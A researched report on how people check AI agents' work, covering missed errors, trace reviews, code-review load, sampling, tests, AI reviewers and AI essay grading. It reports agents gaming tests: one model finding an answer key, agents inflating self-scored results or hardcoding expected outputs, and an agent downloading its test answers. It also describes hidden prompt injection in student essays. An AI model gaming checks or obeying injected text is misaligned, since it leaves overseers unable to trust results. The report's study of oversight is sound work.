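Written explanations of the assertions didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, and people who got a poor explanation were more confident than people who got none (4.25 against 3.99). The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

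### Confidence and skill

People in *Looks Fine to Me* were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence in the work did not match how often it was right. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent error, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident about the code they had actually repaired.

Confidence also hardly changed with the difficulty of the error. People repaired the easiest error, the one involving refunds, in 9 of 12 cases. The hardest was in a task about merging overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged classes that didn't overlap, but only when one ended at the exact moment the next began. One person in 12 repaired it. Average confidence was 4.5 on the easy task and 4.1 on the hard one.

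People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Sixteen participants repaired one of their silent errors and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they repaired. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding an error may well make a person feel thorough. People also spent longer when they dealt with the error, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it, but part of the difference must be the time it takes to make a repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone was about to miss an error.

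Beginners repaired 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups were small (six beginners and seven advanced programmers) and participants rated their own skill. How much people had used AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the chain, because someone who has written billing code has probably got refunds wrong before and so thinks of them, while using agents every day teaches the different skill of getting work out of them. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so they would not have known to ask for help.

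Results improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. People did extra checks as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant, and they recognised the error more often when the evidence was in front of them. One participant concluded from the feedback that there might be a trap and checked harder. Every participant got this feedback, so practice alone might account for the gain. In ordinary work, people are also seldom given a hint that someone has planted errors.

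Visible failures also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People repaired 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at best. It does match what one regular AI user told the researchers in earlier interviews, which was that they become "mindless" once they know the system is doing a good job.

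The overall figure of 39% shouldn't be applied to real work. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the error, so a different choice of errors would have given a different average. The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the errors. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if it had mattered. The counts for the intermediate steps also depend on how the researchers classified what people typed. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of it and agreed with the first 75% of the time. A good deal of misclassification would not erase the large gap between checking and relevant checking, but it might erase the losses of four or five cases at each later step.

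### Why a reasonable process is so persuasive

The programmers could run the code, but many supervisors have little more to check than the answer and the agent's trace. In the aquarium task described earlier, the agent guessed the youth price in six runs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three then got the right figure. One person saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but still trusted it.

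The researchers suspected that the long trace was part of the problem, so in a second study they tried three summaries of it. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" left out the steps and listed what had to be true of the answer, along with the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. People saw each design with a different set of three tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain some or all of the variation in these results.

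When people accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they wrote down was that the process looked reasonable. One said they could imagine following a similar process themselves.

To find out what a family would save with annual passes, a sensible person looks up the ticket prices, multiplies by the number of visits and subtracts the price of the passes. An outline of these steps looks the same whether an agent read the youth price or made it up, so a reviewer can't use it to tell the two apart. Checking the outline can only rule out a foolish approach, which capable agents seldom choose.

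A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise a person's confidence in the answer from 70% to about 73%. People seem to raise theirs much more, perhaps because agreeing with the plan feels like having checked the work.

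A trace also leaves out what the agent didn't do, such as look for a better source. One participant complained that citations lead the reader to check the agent's answer only against the sources the agent used. In the lecturer's case, every link in the table could lead to the old policy page and appear to support the wrong penalty.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of the summaries into a new interface. It listed the requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and showed the agent's assumptions below them. Clicking on any requirement or assumption led to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

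| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Seconds taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
| Confidence (out of 7) when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size g is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. So people found errors faster, judged about as well as before, and felt much more confident when they were wrong. The time saving given earlier is only for wrong answers that people caught. Across all judgements, the saving was 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

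The new design doesn't appear to have helped participants catch more errors. The two percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48, and the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Both of the extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the labels by hand and ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as met in its trace, which made the agent's claims look more official. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed the error elsewhere.

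These numbers are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, all from one technology company. The plausible range for the time saving includes zero, and the range for the added confidence runs from almost nothing to a huge effect. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

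### Checking the result, the process and the side effects

An agent can follow a good process and still get a bad result, or get a good result while causing damage elsewhere. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates process, result and damage in software that judges the work of other agents. These distinctions are just as useful to a person checking an agent's work.

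| Check | Question | Evidence for the 200 essays | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Is the finished work right? | The essay itself, read against the marking scheme | Always, if anyone can judge the result directly |
| Process | Did the agent get there in an acceptable way? | Which policy page and extensions list it used | When the result is hard to judge directly, or the agent will do the job again |
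| Side effects | Did anything else change? | The records before and after, and the sent folder | Whenever the agent could change something |

Rosset and colleagues judge the result by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process by how well the agent acted in the circumstances. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for gets full credit for its process, even though the user has nothing in the cart. A supervisor can use this distinction to decide what to do next. If the process was good but the result failed, she should remove the obstacle, perhaps by giving the agent access. If the process was bad, she needs to change the brief or do the job herself.

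A result can also be right for a bad reason. An agent might guess the youth price correctly, or find the answer key, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of METR's tests. Someone who needs the figure once may not care how the agent got it. If the agent is going to do the same job every week, the process matters, because the agent won't keep guessing correctly.

Side effects need a separate check because nobody can list them all beforehand. Rosset and colleagues give the example of unrequested items in a shopping cart. An agent asked to buy a phone can get the right model at the right price and also buy a warranty. Their software therefore goes through the whole run a second time, looking only for consequences that nobody asked for. A person can usually find these more easily by comparing the state of things before and after the run, especially if she restricted the agent's access at the start. The lecturer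 who gave her agent one draft column has to check only that column and the feedback folder.

Rosset and colleagues' software writes its list of requirements from the task alone, before it receives any of the agent's work. When they let a model write the requirements and score the work in one step, it produced requirements that suited whatever the agent had done. People are probably prone to the same bias, which is another reason to set the acceptance criteria before the work begins.

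Sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an automated checker that gives no verdict on a requirement if a recorded run holds no evidence about it. Supervisors could likewise allow themselves to answer "yes", "no" or "I can't tell from this". If the trace lists the marks as saved but nothing shows them in the system, the right answer is "I can't tell from this", and the next step is to open the system. Read-only access is safest, because a person investigating a wrong mark then can't overwrite it by accident. The VeriCUA checker also never changes the system it is checking.

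A supervisor can also check while the agent is still working. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), which also concerns automated checkers, compared checking every five steps with checking only when the agent reported that it had finished. With the paper's improved checker, the more frequent checks raised the agent's success rate from 24.9% to 26.5% on one set of tasks and from 54.0% to 54.9% on another. Those gains are small, so the main reason for checking early is still that some actions can't be undone.

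### Naming the assumptions

If most checks fail because people don't think to suspect the right thing, a list of possible errors should help. The specification design in the second study was meant to provide one by separating requirements from assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true of the result, and people can usually write it down beforehand. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the result and was hard to foresee.

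The aquarium charges Washington residents a different price, and only two of the twelve participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, the same agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. The difference seems to come from the websites. The museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium shows the resident price only to visitors who tick a box, and the agent took the easier path each time. A line reading "assumes you are not a Washington resident" would let a family from Seattle spot the problem immediately, without knowing how the agent works.

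Participants liked seeing the assumptions, and a few used them to find errors. But people did not catch more wrong answers with the final interface, which listed assumptions. One reason may be that an agent won't list assumptions it hasn't identified, and a short list can lead people to think there were no others.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested features that make people stop and think before they can go on. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to state the assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

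The results are less clear than the abstract's claim that asking about assumptions worked best at reducing overreliance, meaning the acceptance of faulty work. People who got the question about assumptions did significantly better than people who got the "what if" question, but not significantly better than people who got no question. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate verdict were less than half as high after the question about assumptions as with no question.

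The two analyses rank the four groups in exactly opposite orders and disagree about whether people did better on faulty plans or sound ones, yet the paper describes the rankings as consistent. The second analysis may have right and wrong verdicts swapped, in which case the question about assumptions helped considerably. The paper doesn't confirm this, and until the discrepancy is resolved, the study is poor evidence on whether the question helped.

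Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although it had the worst results in the simpler analysis. Employers who choose a checking procedure by asking staff which they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A supervisor can also form her own view before looking at the AI's answer. Most later work on forcing functions builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time.

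Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then change their minds, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. A comparison group had no AI.

| People who picked the right ingredient to remove | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
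| Suggestion and explanation straight away | 56% | 8% |
| A forcing design | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think answered correctly more than three times as often as those who were not, and the share who followed its wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse on those questions than people who had never seen a suggestion. Over all questions, forcing made no difference. The averages imply that people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% correct against 72%), which cancelled out the gain. So forcing is worthwhile mainly where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

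The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait. As in the writing experiment, how much people liked a design was a poor guide to how well it worked. The more people trusted a design and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do on the questions the AI got wrong.

Later results are mixed, so holding back information is not a reliable remedy on its own. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In another experiment, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when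 they saw the complete solution.

Five studies with 731 people in total, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, suggest one reason why remedies work in some cases but not others. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

The lecturer's job includes both situations. If the table shows the submission time, the deadline and the penalty side by side, she can check a late essay in seconds, much faster than if she looked all of that up herself. But to check whether an essay deserves a mark of 58, she has to read it and decide what she would give it. That is the whole job of marking, so covering the agent's mark until she has written down her own adds no work.

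## Checking more work than a person can read

A lecturer could read all 200 essays if she had to, but many people who supervise agents receive far more work than they could ever read and have to decide what to accept without seeing most of it.

### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the program) per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were averaging 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The company labelled about 90% of the new pull requests as AI-written,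 and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. But reviewers had to handle all of the extra work. The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

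| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares and the volumes cover about the same months, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

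The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. But He and colleagues don't claim that quality held. Merging shows only that a change passed review, and review had become lighter. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and traces it to a particular change, which is probably less likely when fewer people have read the code. Neither measure counts defects that remain in the program or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), and the records don't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

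Human review is declining in open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in AI research and development projects on GitHub. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently those who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

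### Reading a sample

The lecturer can read some of the essays closely and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose she picks n essays at random and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n clean essays is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, she solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n random items contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

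Finding no errors in 30 essays is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, or 20 of the 200. There may be no errors in the rest, but a sample of 30 can't show that.

The rule of three is based on an endless supply of essays, so it is slightly too pessimistic for a small batch. The lecturer has found no errors in 30 of her 200 essays, so any errors must be in the other 170. An exact calculation lowers the bound from 20 essays to 17. The correction matters more when the sample is a large part of the batch. After 100 clean essays, the rule gives a bound of six errors and the exact calculation gives four. Showing that errors are rare still takes a lot of reading. To be 95% confident that no more than two of the 200 essays are wrong, she would have to read 126 without finding an error.

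The calculation also assumes that she notices every error in the essays she reads. If she notices half, about as many as people noticed in several of the experiments on checking, her 30 essays give her about as much evidence as 15 checked perfectly, and the bound doubles to roughly 20%.

The rule works even when the errors share a cause. If one outdated policy page has produced 23 wrong marks, a random sample of 30 essays will include at least one of them about 98% of the time. But the sample has to be random. The first 30 essays in the folder might all come from one seminar group, and an agent that picked the sample itself could leave out the essays it had trouble with.

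If she finds one error among the 30, the upper bound rises to about 15%. The cause of the error is more useful than the new bound, because it lets her look for every other essay with the same problem.

Besides taking a random sample, she can choose essays where an error is likely or would do a lot of harm (risk-based sampling), or essays where a small error would change the outcome (borderline sampling).

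| Kind of sample | Essays to read | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 drawn by lot | An upper bound on the error rate for all 200 | Rare errors. If three essays are wrong, a sample of 30 misses all three 61% of the time |
| Risk-based | Late essays, extensions, incomplete files | Whether the agent handled the known risks | Any risk that nobody thought of |
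| Borderline | Marks within two of the pass mark | Whether a small error decided who passed | Large errors, which can move an essay far from the pass mark |

She can use all three, but she should count the results separately. If five of the 23 late essays have wrong marks, that doesn't mean 22% of the others do, and if all 23 are marked correctly, she has still learned very little about the essays that arrived on time.

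Sampling works less well where a single error can do great damage. To show that fewer than one pull request in a thousand has a serious defect, a company would need to check about 3,000 random ones and find no serious defects. The company that He and colleagues studied produced about 7,000 a month on average, so its reviewers would have to read nearly half a month's output closely. A defect in the pull requests they didn't read could still bring down the service.

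### Automated tests

A test runs a piece of work and compares the result with an expected answer. Because a test takes so little effort to run, it can cover every item instead of a sample. A short script could check that each of the 200 totals adds up, each penalty matches the submission time, and each piece of feedback is the right length, but it couldn't check whether an argument deserves a 58.

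*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the kinds of evidence that can support an AI system's results. Formal proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before, are at the top. Executable tests and physical measurements come next. Human judgement and a model's own opinion are near the bottom.

Tests are particularly useful for checking a program translated from one language to another, because the old version already defines the right answers. In 2026, a strong test suite let one engineer supervise the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the language Rust. When the tests were written before the port, the agent doing it hasn't chosen what counts as correct. The supervisor can then focus on failed tests and on what the tests don't cover, such as security or how easy the new code is to maintain.

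A supervisor who relies on tests in this way needs to know how much they cover. For part of their benchmark, AgentMonBench, Sun and colleagues altered five documented behaviours in each of 100 software projects, choosing only changes that the projects' existing tests missed. In one case, a program that was supposed to accept only exactly matching answers began accepting answers with a similar meaning. The researchers wrote a new test for each change, which the original code passed and the altered code failed. Because the changes were chosen this way, the 500 cases don't show how often this happens by accident, but they show that ordinary test suites can miss serious mistakes.

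An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in METR's tests, and its score depended on how METR counted the cheating. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Zhong and colleagues in which agents had to improve scientific machine-learning models and could score their own work. The agents inflated their results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the expected outputs directly into the program.

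A test can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an agent had to check that a program could connect to an outside service. The checks passed, but they had used a saved response and never contacted the service.

Supervisors can make it harder for an agent to pass tests by accident or by cheating. They can keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and run the final check on data the agent has never had. They can also deliberately add, say, 20 faults to the program and count how many the tests detect. If the tests detect only 12, a pass is much weaker evidence that the program works than if they detected all 20.

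### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks another AI system's work. Like an automated test, it can check all of the work, but it can also comment on things nobody has written a test for. It adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking.

Suppose 100 pieces of an agent's work are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 of them. A second reviewer that also catches 80% of errors would reduce the remaining 20 to four if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. If it misses the same errors, all 20 remain, each now approved by two reviewers. The second reviewer's overall catch rate is 80% in both cases, so the supervisor also needs to know how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches.

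Similar models are likely to miss the same errors because they learned from similar data in similar ways. The extreme case is a model that reviews its own work. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, whose developers reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its own correct results from its flawed ones. Current models are far better, but they can still misread a requirement while doing the work and misread it the same way when reviewing it.

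A reviewer model from another company helps only if its errors differ from the agent's. Giving the reviewer the original requirements without the agent's explanation, or having it run the work instead of reading it, also makes the review more independent. For example, a reviewer that opens the current policy page can find a wrong penalty even if it is the same model that did the marking, while a different model that works only from the agent's notes will probably miss it.

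### Finding choices that an agent didn't disclose

AgentMonBench measures how well AI reviewers find decisions that a user would want to know about. One part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The reviewer gets the record up to the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

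Given the raw record, the best of the eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, cited at least one piece of the right evidence in 55% of sessions, while the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so in 34%. On the 500 changes that had passed the existing tests, the models' scores for understanding what had changed ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1.

Sun and colleagues also tried organising the record first, using fixed rules and no AI model to group each action with the request behind it and its result. In the real sessions, this raised the best score from 55% to 61% and the worst from 34% to 37%. Organising the evidence helped in most comparisons, but even the best reviewers cited none of the right evidence in about four sessions out of ten.

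Length makes the task harder. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the records to 42% in the longest third, though the longer sessions may also have been harder in other ways. This is discouraging because long records are the ones people most want to hand to an AI reviewer.

Two AI models graded the answers on meaning. One of them, GLM-5.2, is an earlier version of GLM-5.3, which was one of the models tested, so the researchers averaged the two graders' scores to limit any favouritism. The figures for finding the right evidence don't depend on AI graders, because a program compared the answers with references that people had checked.

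### People working with an AI auditor

An AI reviewer can also help a human reviewer instead of replacing one. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent*, using an AI-generated research paper on predicting the effects of changes in proteins. They altered the paper so that some results no longer matched the code or the records, then gave eight people an hour each to find errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full research records and an audit agent that could search them, answer questions and rerun analyses.

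| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's abstract describes this as 14 times as many valid errors. The difference is large, but it comes from only eight people, and one more find in the first group would have halved the ratio. The second group also had records the first group lacked, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the audit agent. Of the 33 findings, 19 matched no planted error. Some may have been real faults in the original paper, but someone would have to check each one.

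A second experiment shows how much the records matter. The researchers took 50 claims from an AI system's report, falsified 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of false claims it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67. The audit agent scored 0.965 with the full records but 0.268 with only the report, which means it missed at least about two-thirds of the false claims when it had only the report.

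How the records are organised matters too. The same kind of audit did worse on the records of two other AI systems. For one of these systems, the false report left out a warning that the researchers had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues caution that these scores measure whether an auditor can find errors in a record, not whether the science is right. The true figure was always somewhere in the records, so the auditor only had to compare the report with them. If the system had recorded a wrong figure, the report would have matched the record and the comparison would have missed the error.

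Such records are often unavailable. Of the 24 AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution traces or random seeds (starting values for random choices), which are needed to reproduce a run.

### Which errors people and agents catch

Luthra and colleagues studied errors that arose in real work. One scientist used a team of AI agents to run three X-ray experiments on films of tiny crystals, which took more than 50 hours of active work in total. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to specialist agents that operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and plotted the results. Afterwards, an AI pipeline went through every message and identified, for each of 392 corrections, who had made the error and who had caught it first.

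| | Errors introduced | Errors caught first |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| Source not identified | 36 | |

The agents caught about 85% of these errors, including many they had made themselves. They were good at checking statements against files, code and calibration data. For example, they noticed when the scientist named the wrong data folder and when a value was off by a factor of ten.

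The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text in the logs but caught about 15% of the errors, often by looking at the plots. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place, but the points on the map stayed 0.05 mm apart. The scientist noticed, and an agent then found and fixed the faulty code. The scientist also saw that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of crystal structure, and that an agent had calculated directions for signals that weren't there.

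These cases suggest that a person can contribute a lot without reading code, by comparing the output with what they know about the subject. But the counts don't measure how well anyone detects errors, because they leave out errors that nobody caught. They also give a typo the same weight as a fault that spoils an experiment. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement and needed no repair. The proportions come from one scientist at one instrument and may not hold elsewhere.

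Because an Anthropic model had audited agents that also ran on an Anthropic model, Luthra and colleagues had two OpenAI models and a human annotator check samples of the results. The OpenAI models confirmed 79% to 94% of the chains of events they checked, and the human confirmed 62% to 86%. The human checked far fewer chains and may have been stricter. But the gap could also arise because models from different companies read the records in similar ways, so agreement between two AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks.

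### Whether AI review only moves the problem

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two camps among software developers. One thinks human review is the bottleneck that keeps companies from getting the promised gains from AI. The software company StrongDM goes furthest and instructs its agents that humans must not review code. The other camp wants accountable humans involved at every step.

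The volume of work makes it hard to require a human at every step. At the company in He and colleagues' study, a person still approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, and a second look of that kind may add little. AI reviewers also catch things that people miss. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the answers to its own test, and the researchers returned to an earlier point and reran the work with tighter controls.

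The opposing argument is that somebody then has to supervise the reviewer. If people approve an agent's work without reading it, they may do the same with an AI reviewer's report, which is shorter and sounds more authoritative. In the lecturer's case, suppose an AI reviewer checks all 200 essays and flags 25. She reads those 25 and a random 30 of the other 175, and finds no errors in the 30. Up to 15 of the 175 could still be wrong, which is hardly better than the 17 she could claim without the reviewer. The reviewer may have caught most of the errors, but she can't tell that from her reading.

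She can find out more by planting errors. If she plants 20 and the reviewer catches them all, then by the rule of three it probably misses no more than about 15% of errors of that kind. If the reviewer has also found 20 genuine errors, about three more may remain. This works only if the planted errors resemble the genuine ones. A wrong penalty is easy to plant, but a subtle misjudgement of an argument is much harder. She should also give the reviewer some correct work, since a reviewer that flags everything would catch all 20 too.

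AI review still leaves a person to check the reviewer, but that can be easier than checking the work itself. If the AI reviewer reports a specific error with evidence, such as "essay 112 lost ten marks, and the current penalty is five", the person can confirm it in seconds. They can also dispute the finding. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, one participant pointed to a figure that contradicted a supposed error, and the audit agent withdrew the claim. But if the reviewer reports that everything is fine, the person can test that verdict only by reading some of the work it passed.

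## Supervising systems that grade

The lecturer can't look up whether an essay deserves 58 the way she can look up the late penalty. Experienced markers often give the same essay different marks, so the fair standard for a grading system is how closely human markers agree with each other. iAfrica's *Two in Three Learners Use AI Chatbots to Prepare for Exams* (2026) reports an Oxford University Press survey in South Africa, Brazil, the UK and Hong Kong, in which 56% of teachers said they already used AI chatbots for marking.

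### How an AI system grades

A grading system takes a rubric (a marking scheme showing what earns which marks), sometimes a few sample answers with their marks, and the student's work. It returns a score and often written feedback.

Some grading systems learn from answers that people have scored. To build the engine that scores the Texas state school tests, officials collected 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The engine learned which characteristics went with which score.

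A general-purpose language model needs no such training. A teacher gives it the rubric and the essay and asks for one overall mark, a mark for each criterion, or a grade band and then a mark within it. The model writes both the mark and the feedback as text, but the feedback may not describe what led to the mark, so praise for an essay's structure doesn't show that the structure affected the mark.

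Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested this approach on 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked for the students' degrees. In March 2026 they ran the assignments through GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, picked the best prompt for each model, and measured the results on the other 608.

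### Where grading goes wrong

A vague rubric leaves the system to guess what a phrase such as "shows critical analysis" means in a particular department. Human markers also have to guess, and Corsi and colleagues cite research in which experienced assessors in the same department applied criteria differently. In their own experiment, supplying the university's full rubric helped none of the three models and raised Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks out of 100.

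Length and style can also sway the score. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and word count. The human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the combined marks of the three models correlated reliably with 20. Part of that gap arises because combining three models' marks averages out noise, which makes any correlation easier to detect. The pattern mostly disappeared at Nottingham. The models probably reward polish more than people do, but how much more seems to depend on the course.

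Any marker who works from a model answer will have trouble with an unusual but correct one. If all the sample essays explain a historical event by economics, a good essay that explains it by religion will have little in common with them. Someone who knows the subject can recognise a sound argument they haven't seen before. Corsi and colleagues found that the models gave first-class work far too few marks, which is consistent with this problem. But the models also gave the weakest work too many marks, so a general tendency to give middling marks may explain both findings.

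Students can also hide text meant for the grading agent in their essays. A line in white letters, such as "this essay meets every criterion for a first", is invisible to a person reading the page, but a language model receives it with the rest of the essay. This is prompt injection, which Willison worried about in coding agents. If the grading agent can edit the records, a student could use the hidden line to request more than one good mark, which is another reason to let the agent write only to a draft column. The lecturer can convert the essays to plain text and search for words such as "grader" or "instructions", but students can easily avoid those words.

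Errors may affect some groups of students more than others. Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which AI scores varied with gender, race and first language, all of which a model can sometimes infer from the writing. Human markers also have biases. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a large body of evidence on teachers' racial and gender biases, and a study in which marks were inconsistent before and after lunch.

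One lecturer can hardly measure such a bias by herself. Suppose she compares the agent's marks with her own on 40 essays, eight of them by students writing in a second language, and the differences typically vary by about seven marks. Her estimate of the bias against second-language writers could be off by more than five marks either way. A department would have to pool results from several courses to detect a bias of two or three marks.

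### What agreement statistics measure

Correlation shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. If an AI gave every essay exactly 15 marks too few, the correlation with the human marks would be a perfect 1, even though some students would fail wrongly. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) therefore gives priority to quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which also counts how far apart the marks are. QWK is popular enough that *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) could gather 890 values of it for the same ten short-answer questions. The formula is:

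κ = 1 − Σ(w·O) / Σ(w·E)

- O is the number of essays with a given combination of human grade and AI grade.
- E is the number to expect in that combination if the two sets of grades were unrelated. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of essays.
- w is the penalty for the disagreement, which is the square of the number of grades between the two. A gap of one grade costs 1 and a gap of two costs 4. (Statisticians usually divide every penalty by a constant, but it cancels out.)

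The sums run over all the combinations. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, a person and an AI each graded 100 essays. The expected numbers are in brackets.

| Human grade | AI: fail | AI: pass | AI: first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 (0.2) | 8 (5.8) | 0 (4) | 10 |
| Pass | 0 (1) | 46 (29) | 4 (20) | 50 |
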